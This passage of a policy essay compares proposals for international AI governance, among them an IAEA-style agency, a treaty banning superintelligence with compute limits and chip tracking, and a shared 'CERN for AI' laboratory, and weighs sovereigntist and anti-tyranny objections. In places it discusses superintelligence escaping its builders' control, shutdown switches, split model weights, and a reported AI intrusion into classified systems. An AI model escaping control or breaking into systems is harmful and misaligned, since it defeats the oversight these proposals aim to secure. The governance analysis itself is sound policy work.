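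AI could upset this calculation in either direction. If a secret project could give its owner a permanent advantage over everyone else, *g* would be enormous and the cheater would be too strong to punish afterwards. But if superintelligence were likely to escape its builders' control, cheating would endanger the cheater as well. *g* might then be negative, and states would hold back even without a penalty. The objection therefore depends partly on whether AI can be controlled, and a government's choice depends on what it believes about that. Two governments with the same cynical view of treaties could behave differently because only one of them thinks AI is controllable.

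### Sovereigntism outside the American right

In February 2026, American officials rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty" (the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the United States offered partners "sovereign" capabilities built from American chips, cloud services and models. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told governments that they need not control every layer of the technology at home, and recommended "innovation sovereignty" instead (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). A country worried about depending on American companies may feel that this does not solve the problem.

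Chinese doctrine puts more weight on equality between states and on non-interference. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, but supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

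A country can be both multilateralist and sovereigntist if the institution it supports consists of states and has little power over them, although the American debate tends to treat the two positions as opposites. China combined them when it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, promised that the organization would respect sovereignty and each country's "national conditions". Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more soon joined, and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

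Most of China's doctrine on AI consists of general principles that it has long applied to human rights and the internet. Its complaint about exclusive groups is more specific to AI, since it concerns the supply of advanced chips, but it also shows that two claims to sovereignty within the doctrine conflict. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, other countries may have to sell it the chips, yet they can refuse if every country has full authority over its own exports. Settling the conflict would require a rule that at least one side did not choose.

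In developing countries, people who want sovereignty in AI often worry less about international bodies than about rich states and companies, to which a country can lose control without signing a treaty. Okolo and Raji call dependence on systems designed elsewhere a form of "technological colonialism". They also object that countries with different needs come under pressure to adopt the EU's rules.

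In its non-binding 2024 strategy, the African Union tried to frame AI risk differently from the EU, whose AI Act sorts systems by how risky they are, from minimal to unacceptable. The African strategy sorts risks by what they might damage, and includes harm to the environment and to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. Okolo and Raji also want countries like the Union's members to have more influence in global governance.

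Sovereignty can mean several things. Drawing on the political scientist Stephen Krasner, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* distinguishes among a state's recognition by other states, its freedom from outside interference, and its control over what crosses its borders. An inspectorate would reduce freedom from interference but might increase a small country's control over dangers arriving from abroad. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, spread across data, computing power, models and norms. On that view, a country could accept inspectors in its largest data centres and still run its own models in its own languages, unless its government regarded any inspection as an insult to the state.

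### A tyranny with no outside

Somin opposes world government but does not value national sovereignty for its own sake. He supports free trade and largely open borders, and calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world. He objects that nobody could leave a world government. People have always escaped bad rulers by moving elsewhere, and the fear of losing people and businesses gives rulers a reason to behave better.

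Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a state covering the world would end in "a soulless despotism". Scholars disagree about what he meant. Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, reads him as objecting to a world state created by force. If she is right, his objection largely doesn't apply to a body that states join freely. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), thinks the danger lies in the world state itself, however it began. Its affairs would be too remote for ordinary people to follow, so public debate would decline. Without foreign rivals, its rulers would also have no need to allow the freedom that makes a country rich enough to compete.

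The economist Bryan Caplan gives a more modern version. In a post on Econlib (2005), he argued that totalitarian states last only if each generation of leaders believes in the system, and that contact with freer and richer countries weakens this belief. A totalitarian state can't cut off that contact without falling behind its rivals, but a world government would have no rivals. In Econlib (2008), he warned those who want countries to unite against global threats that "unification itself is the greater threat". He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand, though he called the figure guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over the danger.

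Somin argues that a small annual risk of dictatorship becomes a large one over time. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance of this happening within a century would be 63%. Somin gives the figure as 37%, but that is the chance that democracy would survive (0.99^100), so the correct figure strengthens his argument. The result depends almost entirely on the 1%, which he chose for illustration. At 0.1% a year, the chance over a century would be about 10%.

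Archibugi reverses one of the main premises by assuming, in *La democracia cosmopolita* (2004), that a warlike system of states makes democracy harder within states. Governments facing foreign enemies do often find it easier to silence critics at home, so rivalry between states can help rulers as well as restrain them. Neither Kant's argument nor Archibugi's shows which effect is larger.

This argument does not depend on AI, but AI would make it more serious. Kant expected a world despotism to decay into anarchy because laws lose their force over great distances. AI that could watch everyone might remove that limit. Caplan feared any technology that solved the problem of succession, and an AI system trained to enforce a dead ruler's wishes would solve it. Past dictators also needed millions of soldiers and officials, who sometimes refused to obey, and machines could replace many of them.

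Much of the objection to world government therefore applies to a shared laboratory with the world's strongest AI, even if its founders only wanted to do research. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* argues that such a project takes power away from everyone outside it, whatever its purpose. On this view, an international coalition would be better than a single company or country, but would not necessarily escape the objection.

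Supporters answer that power may become concentrated anyway. If the alternative is one company or one government with superintelligence, a joint body might reduce the risk of tyranny. A fair comparison would treat joint control as worthwhile only if:

reduction in the risk of AI catastrophe > added risk of lasting tyranny × badness of tyranny relative to catastrophe

Suppose, using invented numbers, that joint control cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and that a lasting tyranny would be just as bad as the catastrophe. Joint control is then worthwhile if it raises the risk of tyranny from 2% to 5%, but not if that risk rises to 8%. If a race between companies and governments already carried an 8% risk of tyranny, joint control at 5% would reduce both risks. The disagreement is largely about what would happen without an international body, which depends on AI as much as on institutions.

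### Whether safeguards would work

The usual answer to the danger of tyranny is to divide power inside the body. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for an internal power grab to be dealt with. MacAskill would also divide power between countries. The United States would have 52% of the votes in his shared project, and major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The project would split the encrypted model weights between the founders, and leaders from every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres.

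The voting rule protects some members much better than others. The nine founders would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass any major decision without support from other members. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, and all the members except the United States would together hold only 48%. The United States could therefore block enforcement against itself, much as permanent members of the Security Council can. MacAskill acknowledges that his plan underrepresents most of humanity, but defends it as perhaps the best the United States would accept.

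Methods such as Shamir's secret sharing can protect a stored model well by splitting its weights so that, for example, any six of nine holders can rebuild them while five learn nothing. To use the model, though, the project would normally have to reassemble the weights on the computers that run it, and whoever controlled those computers could then misuse or copy the model.

A more basic problem with all internal checks is that the people in charge can abandon them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging competing Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good. With several projects, each has to sell good products and has rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct. In a single project, such restraints would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Somin similarly argues that central governments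 in the United States, Canada and Australia gained power over time despite the written limits in their federal constitutions, often during crises.

Inspection without ownership deals with this better. An agency that inspects data centres but has no powerful AI can't easily become a tyrant, just as nuclear inspectors can't threaten anyone with a bomb. Rival projects would still limit each other's power. The agency could still abuse its position by favouring one country's companies or collecting more information than it needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* answers worries about surveillance partly by noting that the US government already does a great deal of it. Existing surveillance is a poor reason to allow more, but the agreement also promises further safeguards against misuse, which are more relevant.

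Inspection also leaves the strongest AI with whichever company or government built it. People who mainly fear a global tyrant should prefer an inspectorate to a shared laboratory, but those more worried about an AI race may find inspection too weak, because it relies on other states to act on the findings.

A right of withdrawal only partly answers the complaint that nobody could leave, because only governments can use it. It does little for someone whose own government supports the tyranny. It also does little for a country leaving a laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, since that country loses its vote and remains exposed to the laboratory's power. And if a country can leave and start training its own superintelligence the next day, the agreement no longer prevents a race.

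MacAskill mentions an alternative, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founding member would own some of the project's chips and could destroy them if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. Leaving in this way would weaken the project without giving the departing country an AI of its own. But under MacAskill's plan, half the computing power would be in the United States. If ownership were divided the same way and every other founder destroyed its chips, the United States would still have half the original computing power and no partners to restrain it.

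## The case made for an international AI agency

An international AI agency would check on AI that others build. People who have proposed one since 2023 agree on little else. Some want inspectors who can stop a training run, while others want advisers who help governments write better rules. Their reasons vary just as much, and some are far more specific to AI than others.

### What the agencies would do

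The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for "something like an IAEA". They thought that within ten years AI might do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that reacting to harm afterwards was not enough, because AI might also pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Their agency would deal only with projects above a threshold of capability or compute. Projects below it would need no licences or audits, and each country would still decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies would adopt some of the rules voluntarily at first, and national governments would follow.

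Altman has since changed both the body he proposes and his reason for it. *Sam Altman called for the creation of an "IAEA for artificial intelligence"* (Kalak, 2026) reports that at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he again proposed an organisation similar to the IAEA, this time to coordinate risk assessment and transparency. He warned that centralising AI in one company or country could be disastrous. In July he called in the *Financial Times* for a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) points out that he left out the United Nations. As these reports describe them, neither of the later proposals clearly includes the power to inspect, which was central to the first.

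*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would examine governments instead of companies and certify those that have adequate rules for AI and enforce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' oversight of their airlines in a similar way. Military AI would be exempt. National regulators would license the largest models, the firms that train them and the biggest data centres, and a small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it. Foreign inspectors would stay out of the leading laboratories, because anyone who studies a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety may also learn how to build one.

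*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency closer to the IAEA. It would monitor companies and data centres itself and spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. The agency would grow slowly. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and agree on common methods, which governments would turn into standards at their regular AI summits. Remote monitoring of chips would come next. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the last stage, perhaps to check a random sample of chips for tampering. Belfield notes that the IAEA began work in 1957 but did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. If OpenAI's ten-year forecast is even roughly right, an AI agency that took as long would start inspections too late.

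Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Hall, a British computer scientist, ask the least of governments. Their agency would collect evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, and would not let the United States and China delay the process.

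### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025 and published in July 2026. They believe that AI companies are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, before somebody builds superintelligence. They report that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and they themselves consider even that unacceptable. They therefore want governments to prevent superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which may take decades.

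1. The United States and China form an Executive Council, and either can veto its decisions. A technical body does the daily work. In an emergency its director-general can change the limits at once, but only for 30 days.
2. Members ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
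3. Within 120 days, members find and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring them all into declared facilities.
4. Monitors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Members normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.
5. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, using cameras, measurements of power and repeat runs of declared work. If they can't tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.
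6. Members ban research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. They rely on intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers to catch violations.
7. Members respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and can go on to disrupt the project by other means.

Some companies have already trained models with more compute than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale.

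The ban on research is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They defend it with an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would then need this much after *t* years:

10^24 / 3^t

That figure falls to 10^22, the level below which nobody needs approval, when 3^t reaches 100, which takes a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Without the research ban, a model that requires a forbidden training run in the first year could be trained on a small, unregistered cluster by the fifth. The council could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor people's home computers.

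Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, calls for a similar ban with a simpler structure. Miotti runs the campaign group ControlAI and earlier proposed the consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI. Under the new plan, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then reach an agreement with other countries. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. Miotti warns that smaller chips and better algorithms could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

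In 2023, Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI rejected a ban on building superintelligence. They wrote that the cost of building it falls every year and the number of developers is growing rapidly, so stopping it would take something like global surveillance, which might still fail. But the same trends would make it harder for the agency OpenAI proposed to find every project above its threshold. Licensing may need less surveillance than a ban, since developers with a legal route have less reason to hide, but it would still need a good deal because those who expected to fail the safety tests would have a strong reason to avoid detection.

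### Which premises are about AI

The table applies the substitution test to the main premises of each proposal, asking whether each one still works for another technology.

| Proposal | Premise | Substitute for AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence could end humanity, so nobody should wait for harm before acting | Social media | Fails: AI-specific |
| OpenAI | The use of compute and energy would reveal the largest projects | Engineered viruses | Fails: AI-specific |
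| OpenAI | A technology this dangerous needs an international authority | Engineered viruses | Works: general |
| Altman in 2026, as Kalak reports | No single company or country should control a powerful technology | Vaccines | Works: general |
| Trager and colleagues | Inspecting the product closely can teach a rival how to make a copy | Food hygiene | Fails: AI-specific |
| Trager and colleagues | Countries will regulate properly to keep their access to markets | Aircraft | Works: general |
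| Belfield | Frontier training needs scarce chips and huge data centres | Engineered viruses | Fails: AI-specific |
| Belfield | The IAEA has worked well, so a similar agency can too | Engineered viruses | Works: general |
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and building it anywhere endangers everyone | Genetically modified crops | Fails: AI-specific |
| Scher and colleagues | Governments will cooperate once they understand the danger | Fossil fuels | Works: general |
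| Miotti | No country would gain by building it | Nuclear weapons | Fails: AI-specific |
| Chesterman and Hall | The technology changes faster than governments can regulate it | Social media | Works: general |
| Chesterman and Hall | Companies should not define the public interest for everyone | Medicines | Works: general |
| Chesterman and Hall | Every country that feels the effects should have a seat at the table | Geoengineering | Works: general |

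Most of the AI-specific premises concern how dangerous AI is or whether inspectors could find the people building it. Almost none of the premises about what governments would do are specific to AI. Engineers could therefore check much of what these writers say about detection, one part of the formula for an agency's success. The writers' confidence in two other parts, agreement and an effective response, comes largely from their views of governments and institutions.

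Miotti's premise that no country would gain is an exception, because it bases a prediction about governments on a claim about AI. States wanted nuclear weapons partly because they could control them. If nobody can control superintelligence, a government that cheated on a ban would endanger itself too, but this would deter only governments that believed they couldn't control it.

Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once leaders understand the risk, but the only AI-specific reason they give is the size of the danger. Climate change is a discouraging comparison, because governments have understood its danger for decades and many still do less about it than they have promised. Politicians might respond more strongly to the threat of extinction within a few years than to warming over a century, but that is a guess.

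Chesterman and Hall base their case on four problems: speed, fragmented national rules, companies that escape accountability, and unequal benefits. None of these premises depends on how AI works, and all four would justify much the same agency for social media or gene editing. Speed looks like the most AI-specific, but it supports their conclusion only when combined with a general belief in international bodies. International organisations usually act more slowly than national governments, and Chesterman and Hall admit that UN processes "move slowly", so a sovereigntist could cite speed as a reason to leave AI to national regulators.

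The proposals divide in a similar way over which developments would require revising them. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on more compute, and says that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Chesterman and Hall could keep their whole argument if either happened. Their case is no worse than Belfield's for this, because an agency that never inspects data centres doesn't need them to be easy to find, and most of what they say about accountability may well be true of AI as well as of other technologies.

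### Why governments would join

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often say that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the leading AI powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of each new model will show how serious the threat is. Tests could show whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but a government that thinks AI is vital to its security may decide that it needs more AI. Roberts and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to cooperation, since states see AI as a source of economic and military advantage over each other.

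Other critics object that AI is intangible software. Belfield answers that training depends on physical resources. If the trends of 2024 continue, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good answer for training, provided that inspectors can tell what the chips are doing, but it does not help with a finished model, which people can copy like any other file.

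Belfield answers the complaint that the IAEA has failed by saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. Even if that is correct, it is evidence about institutions in general and would support an agency for almost anything. The IAEA has also had failures, so the relevance of its record depends on whether an AI agency would face the easier cases or the harder ones.

In Belfield's proposal, the main incentive for joining is access to chips. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. Countries could not get round this by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years. This AI-specific incentive is probably strong for a country such as Saudi Arabia, which imports its chips, but it is much less suited to China. According to Roberts and colleagues, a Chinese delegate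 told the UN Security Council in 2023 that American export controls on chips were damaging prospects for cooperation on AI. Belfield expects an agency of US allies without China, partly for this reason and partly because the allies fear espionage. Such an agency could reassure its members about each other, but China, the rival that worries them most, would not be a member.

Trager and colleagues would use trade more broadly. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. To keep its certificate, a country would have to write these bans into its laws. Punishing a violator normally requires several governments to act, and each would rather leave it to the others. Under this plan, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. The plan borrows from aviation, where the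 United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulators fall below international standards. However, customs officers can identify an airliner more easily than they can tell which AI helped to design a product. Trager and colleagues admit that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

Trager and colleagues doubt that the UN would be the right home for the organisation they propose. The five permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they have similar interests in safe aviation. Their interests diverge on AI, and some might use inspections to learn about a rival's best companies. Trager and colleagues therefore also consider an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies and charities.

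### People who argue against their outlook

On the separation test, the proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Miotti at least show that someone can argue for international control without much faith in the UN. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement gives power to the United States and China because they lead in AI, and other countries join under their influence or pressure. Miotti appeals to national interest and never mentions the UN. But neither proposal shows what these writers thought about international institutions before they considered AI, and both rely on the history of nuclear arms control.

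Steve Bannon, a nationalist and former adviser to Donald Trump, may be a clearer example. Miotti lists him among the people who called in autumn 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, along with Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. People with such different politics probably share a belief about AI. Still, Bannon could support a prohibition without accepting Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which a sovereigntist would find much harder to accept than the prohibition.

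In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) admire the IAEA but reject it as a model for AI because the technologies differ. They call its safeguards "extraordinarily successful", apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and say that the agency has helped to reverse most of the violations it found, though not North Korea's. Nuclear weapons require special materials, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is software with uses everywhere, and developers release some models for anyone to download.

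Afina and Lewis are mostly discussing a different stage of AI from Belfield. They accept that training can take supercomputers and heavy investment, but worry about containing AI once people are using it. Belfield would inspect the training. Those inspections would come at the right stage if the main danger comes from building a system, but too late if it comes from what millions of people do with existing systems.

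Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential or catastrophic risk from AI. The evidence of danger has grown since then. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. That is a grave threat to security, although it does not establish a risk of extinction. It also does not answer their other objection, because a more dangerous program is no easier to contain.

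Afina and Lewis still suggested an international body, either an agency like the IPCC to supply evidence or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly updates the world's rules on radio. Their general outlook may explain why they wanted such a body at all, but their objection to inspectors rested on facts about AI.

Roberts and colleagues, who want to strengthen existing organisations, fit the test less well. Some of their reasons are about AI, such as its importance to the rivalry between the United States and China, but others are about institutions in general, such as the failure of post-war organisations to adapt. They also think governments agree less than their statements suggest. All the G20 members endorsed fairness in AI, but the EU has treated fairness as a reason to ban some facial recognition, while China has allowed systems that recognise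 ethnicity. Such examples could lead someone who knows little about AI to distrust new institutions.

### What company heads gain

Altman keeps proposing an AI agency even though it would regulate his own company. One possible reason is that common rules save money. Belfield points out that companies facing a dozen different regimes might have to supply the same information in a dozen ways, or even repeat expensive training runs. Trager and colleagues add that companies under strict rules at home want their foreign competitors to face the same ones. A disaster caused by one careless company could also frighten the public and investors away from the whole industry, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power. Two of the twelve people who wrote the Trager report worked at Microsoft, so they were well placed to know what companies want, but they may also have wanted the same things.

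The details of OpenAI's proposal suited the company. The proposal would have applied to future superintelligence, while OpenAI thought its existing products posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies and needed no special regime. Supporting an agency that governments might create years later places little burden on a company, and can help it if the proposal draws attention away from national laws that a parliament could pass now.

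OpenAI's threshold would exempt small companies and fall on the leaders, so it only partly fits the common suspicion that large companies want regulation to burden smaller rivals. A start-up might still hesitate to grow past the threshold if a licence were expensive. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run costs, in which case the effect would be minor.

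Altman's audiences may also have influenced his proposals. Kalak reports that OpenAI was planning to expand its infrastructure in India with local partners, and that more than 100 million people there used ChatGPT each week. A warning against leaving AI to one country was likely to appeal to an audience in New Delhi, while an American audience might prefer the US-led forum he proposed five months later. He may have changed his mind, or thought a forum more achievable, but the changes in his proposals make it harder to treat his support as evidence for any particular agency.

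Company heads could give better evidence than another speech by accepting a disadvantage, such as letting independent inspectors into their own data centres before competitors had to. Voluntary bodies have a poor record of producing such concessions. Roberts and colleagues mention the Partnership on AI, which technology companies set up with charities and academics in 2016. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 after concluding that the partnership had failed to change its member companies' attitudes.

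### What the nuclear comparison can support

OpenAI, Belfield, Miotti, and Scher and colleagues all borrow from nuclear history, and critics often reply that the two technologies are too different. Hatz reviewed 43 works to find out how researchers use the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint collection and the wider web for English-language works on AI and nuclear governance, and followed up their references. She included works that focused on AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case, but left out those that hardly discussed a nuclear example or made no recommendations for AI.

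These rules suit her purpose, but they favour people who find the comparison helpful. Someone who thinks nuclear history is irrelevant to AI is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it, so the 43 works can't show how many experts accept the comparison.

Hatz found that researchers use the nuclear analogy in three ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence. Dan Hendrycks and others, for example, adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction to a world where each power could sabotage a rival's AI projects. Researchers also draw warnings from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead. Finally, the analogy makes radical ideas easier to discuss, because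 officials in the 1940s seriously considered the Baruch Plan, which was also radical.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but only a partial defence of an "IAEA for AI". A warning can be useful because two cases differ, but a plan to copy an institution requires them to be alike in whatever made the institution work. Belfield's plan depends on advanced chips being scarce and easy to track, as enriched uranium is, and none of Hatz's three uses helps to show that they are. Hatz reports that most analyses of the IAEA model stress its limits, including the speed of AI, the role of private companies and the lack of any shared shock like Hiroshima. In 2021, Chesterman was among those who said software was hard to control, and the agency he now proposes with Hall would not depend on controlling it.

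The history of nuclear weapons can also count against people who compare AI to them. Hatz cites a study in which Benjamin Boudreaux and others concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could say much the same of an agency that began with US allies and controlled access to chips. Miotti answers doubts about a treaty by noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence may explain much of that, but it works only if governments control their weapons, and Miotti thinks they could not control superintelligence.

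## The case made for a shared AI laboratory

Some people propose a shared AI laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI", either instead of an agency or alongside one. In a 2023 project for an AI governance course, Darryl Wright complained that some of these proposals were vague and that it was unclear whether their goal was safety or more capable AI. The proposals have since become more detailed, but people still use the name for at least three different projects.

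### Three projects with one name

In Brussels, a "CERN for AI" is mainly a way for Europe to catch up with the United States and China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), said in Paris in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea". The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank (then called the International Centre for Future Generations), had already made the case in 2024. Its *CERN for AI* argues that Europe has fallen behind mainly because it invests less money and spreads its efforts too thinly, and that a joint laboratory would let it build its own frontier models. The think tank complained that earlier proposals dealt only with AI in science and universities. It hoped for a European market share worth trillions of euros.

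Some scientists want something closer to the original CERN. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens call for a pan-European research centre under a treaty between governments. Both are on the board of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories. Pierre Baldi makes a similar case for academic research in general. He thinks plans for groups of universities to share computers, with budgets of $10 million to $100 million, are at least 100 times too small. He would prefer a project on the scale of CERN's largest collider or the James Webb Space Telescope.

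Others want one secure laboratory for the most dangerous AI. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries gradually merge their frontier work into a single civilian project. The Future of Life Institute (2024) also proposes bringing frontier training into one facility, and would add an international agency to monitor everyone else. Miotti's consortium and MacAskill's shared project are similar proposals.

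| | European catch-up laboratory | Public research centre | Joint secure laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Centre for Future Generations | Hoos and Irgens | Brundage |
| Main aim | Trustworthy frontier models and a stronger European industry | Research that no single European country could afford | Safe development of AI more intelligent than people |
| First members | EU and nearby countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Willing EU states and like-minded countries | The United States and its allies, with China soon after |
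| Other developers | Carry on as before | Carry on as before | Join, or fall far behind |
| How others benefit | Open models at first, then licences | Researchers take what they learn back home | Access to the AI, often in weaker versions |

Brundage commented on a draft of the Centre for Future Generations' main plan, one of the plan's writers commented on Brundage's essay, and Belfield, who proposed an agency, commented on both. Their agreement that a shared laboratory deserves serious study is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently.

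### A European blueprint

The most detailed plan is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025. Its laboratory would admit the EU countries and their partners in the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would see only the less sensitive research. The members could suspend or expel a country that passed on secret technology or deliberately obstructed the laboratory.

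Politicians representing the members would sit on the governing board. The think tank believes AI is so political that a board of neutral experts would lead governments to influence it covertly. Two independent panels of experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on whether it should build or release larger models. Companies could advise but not vote.

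Major decisions could require large majorities of both the full members and the founders. The blueprint leaves the size of those majorities to negotiation, although it would determine who could block a decision. If all 33 eligible countries joined with one vote each and the threshold were two-thirds, any 12 could block a decision, even the 12 smallest.

The board would set strategy and leave daily decisions to the staff. The think tank based this part of the design on ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would have three months to develop a plan and defend it before experts, and then five to seven years to carry it out with few restrictions. The think tank would be satisfied if only about a tenth of the programmes met their goals, as long as the successes were large. At least a quarter of the laboratory's staff spending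 and computing power would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable.

The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, or roughly eight times as much per year as CERN's members now pay. About €25 billion would go on data centres. The blueprint estimates that €400 million can buy and connect some 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so €25 billion would pay for about 310,000 at the same price. The EU, national governments and companies would provide most of the money at the start, and licences and renting out spare computing power would bring in some income later. AI chips last about four years, so governments would soon have to pay to replace many of them.

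Work would take place at two levels of security. Universities and companies across Europe would do most of the less sensitive research, using several computing sites. The laboratory's own staff would almost always do research that could also help an attacker, such as work on cybersecurity, at a central site. This arrangement has a political advantage, since many countries could receive funding even though only one could host the central site.

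The blueprint proposes releasing models in stages to reconcile open science with security. The laboratory would publish its early models for anyone to use. Once a model became too dangerous to publish, trusted companies could license its weights in return for helping to fund the research. If licensing also became too risky, the laboratory would keep the weights and sell access to the model. It might then earn more than it spent, and the members could share the surplus.

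This is a reasonable way to handle risk, but at the last stage the laboratory would sell access to its models much as OpenAI does, with governments on its board. A start-up in Portugal that had built its product on free models would have to buy access like any other customer. The members would also have a financial reason to decide that a model was too dangerous to give away.

### How much of CERN is left

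Hoos and Irgens list six features that they think made CERN successful, and the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint would change at least four of them. CERN rests on a treaty, but the Centre prefers a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private partnership under EU law, because a treaty could take years. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN takes only public money, according to Hoos and Irgens, while the laboratory would also take money from companies. CERN's council includes a scientist from each country, but the laboratory's board would consist of politicians. CERN concentrates its work in one place, while much of the laboratory's research would be spread across Europe.

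There are sensible reasons for each change. AI moves faster than particle physics, and an AI laboratory would have to protect its work from being copied, which the operators of a collider do not. But the more the plan departs from CERN, the weaker CERN's success is as evidence that it would work. CERN shows that European governments can jointly fund a laboratory for decades and run it well, though it has never had to compete with American companies to launch a product first.

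### Brundage's joint laboratory

Brundage starts with security because he expects thieves to take whatever the laboratory builds. He writes that no existing AI data centre is both large and secure. He proposes that companies and governments take four steps, which would overlap in practice.

1. They design chips and data centres secure enough to keep model weights from even the most capable attackers.
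2. They pool their safety research, test each other's models, and agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone builds a more capable system.
3. They combine their computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They share the benefits around the world, mostly through remote access and weaker versions of the AI.

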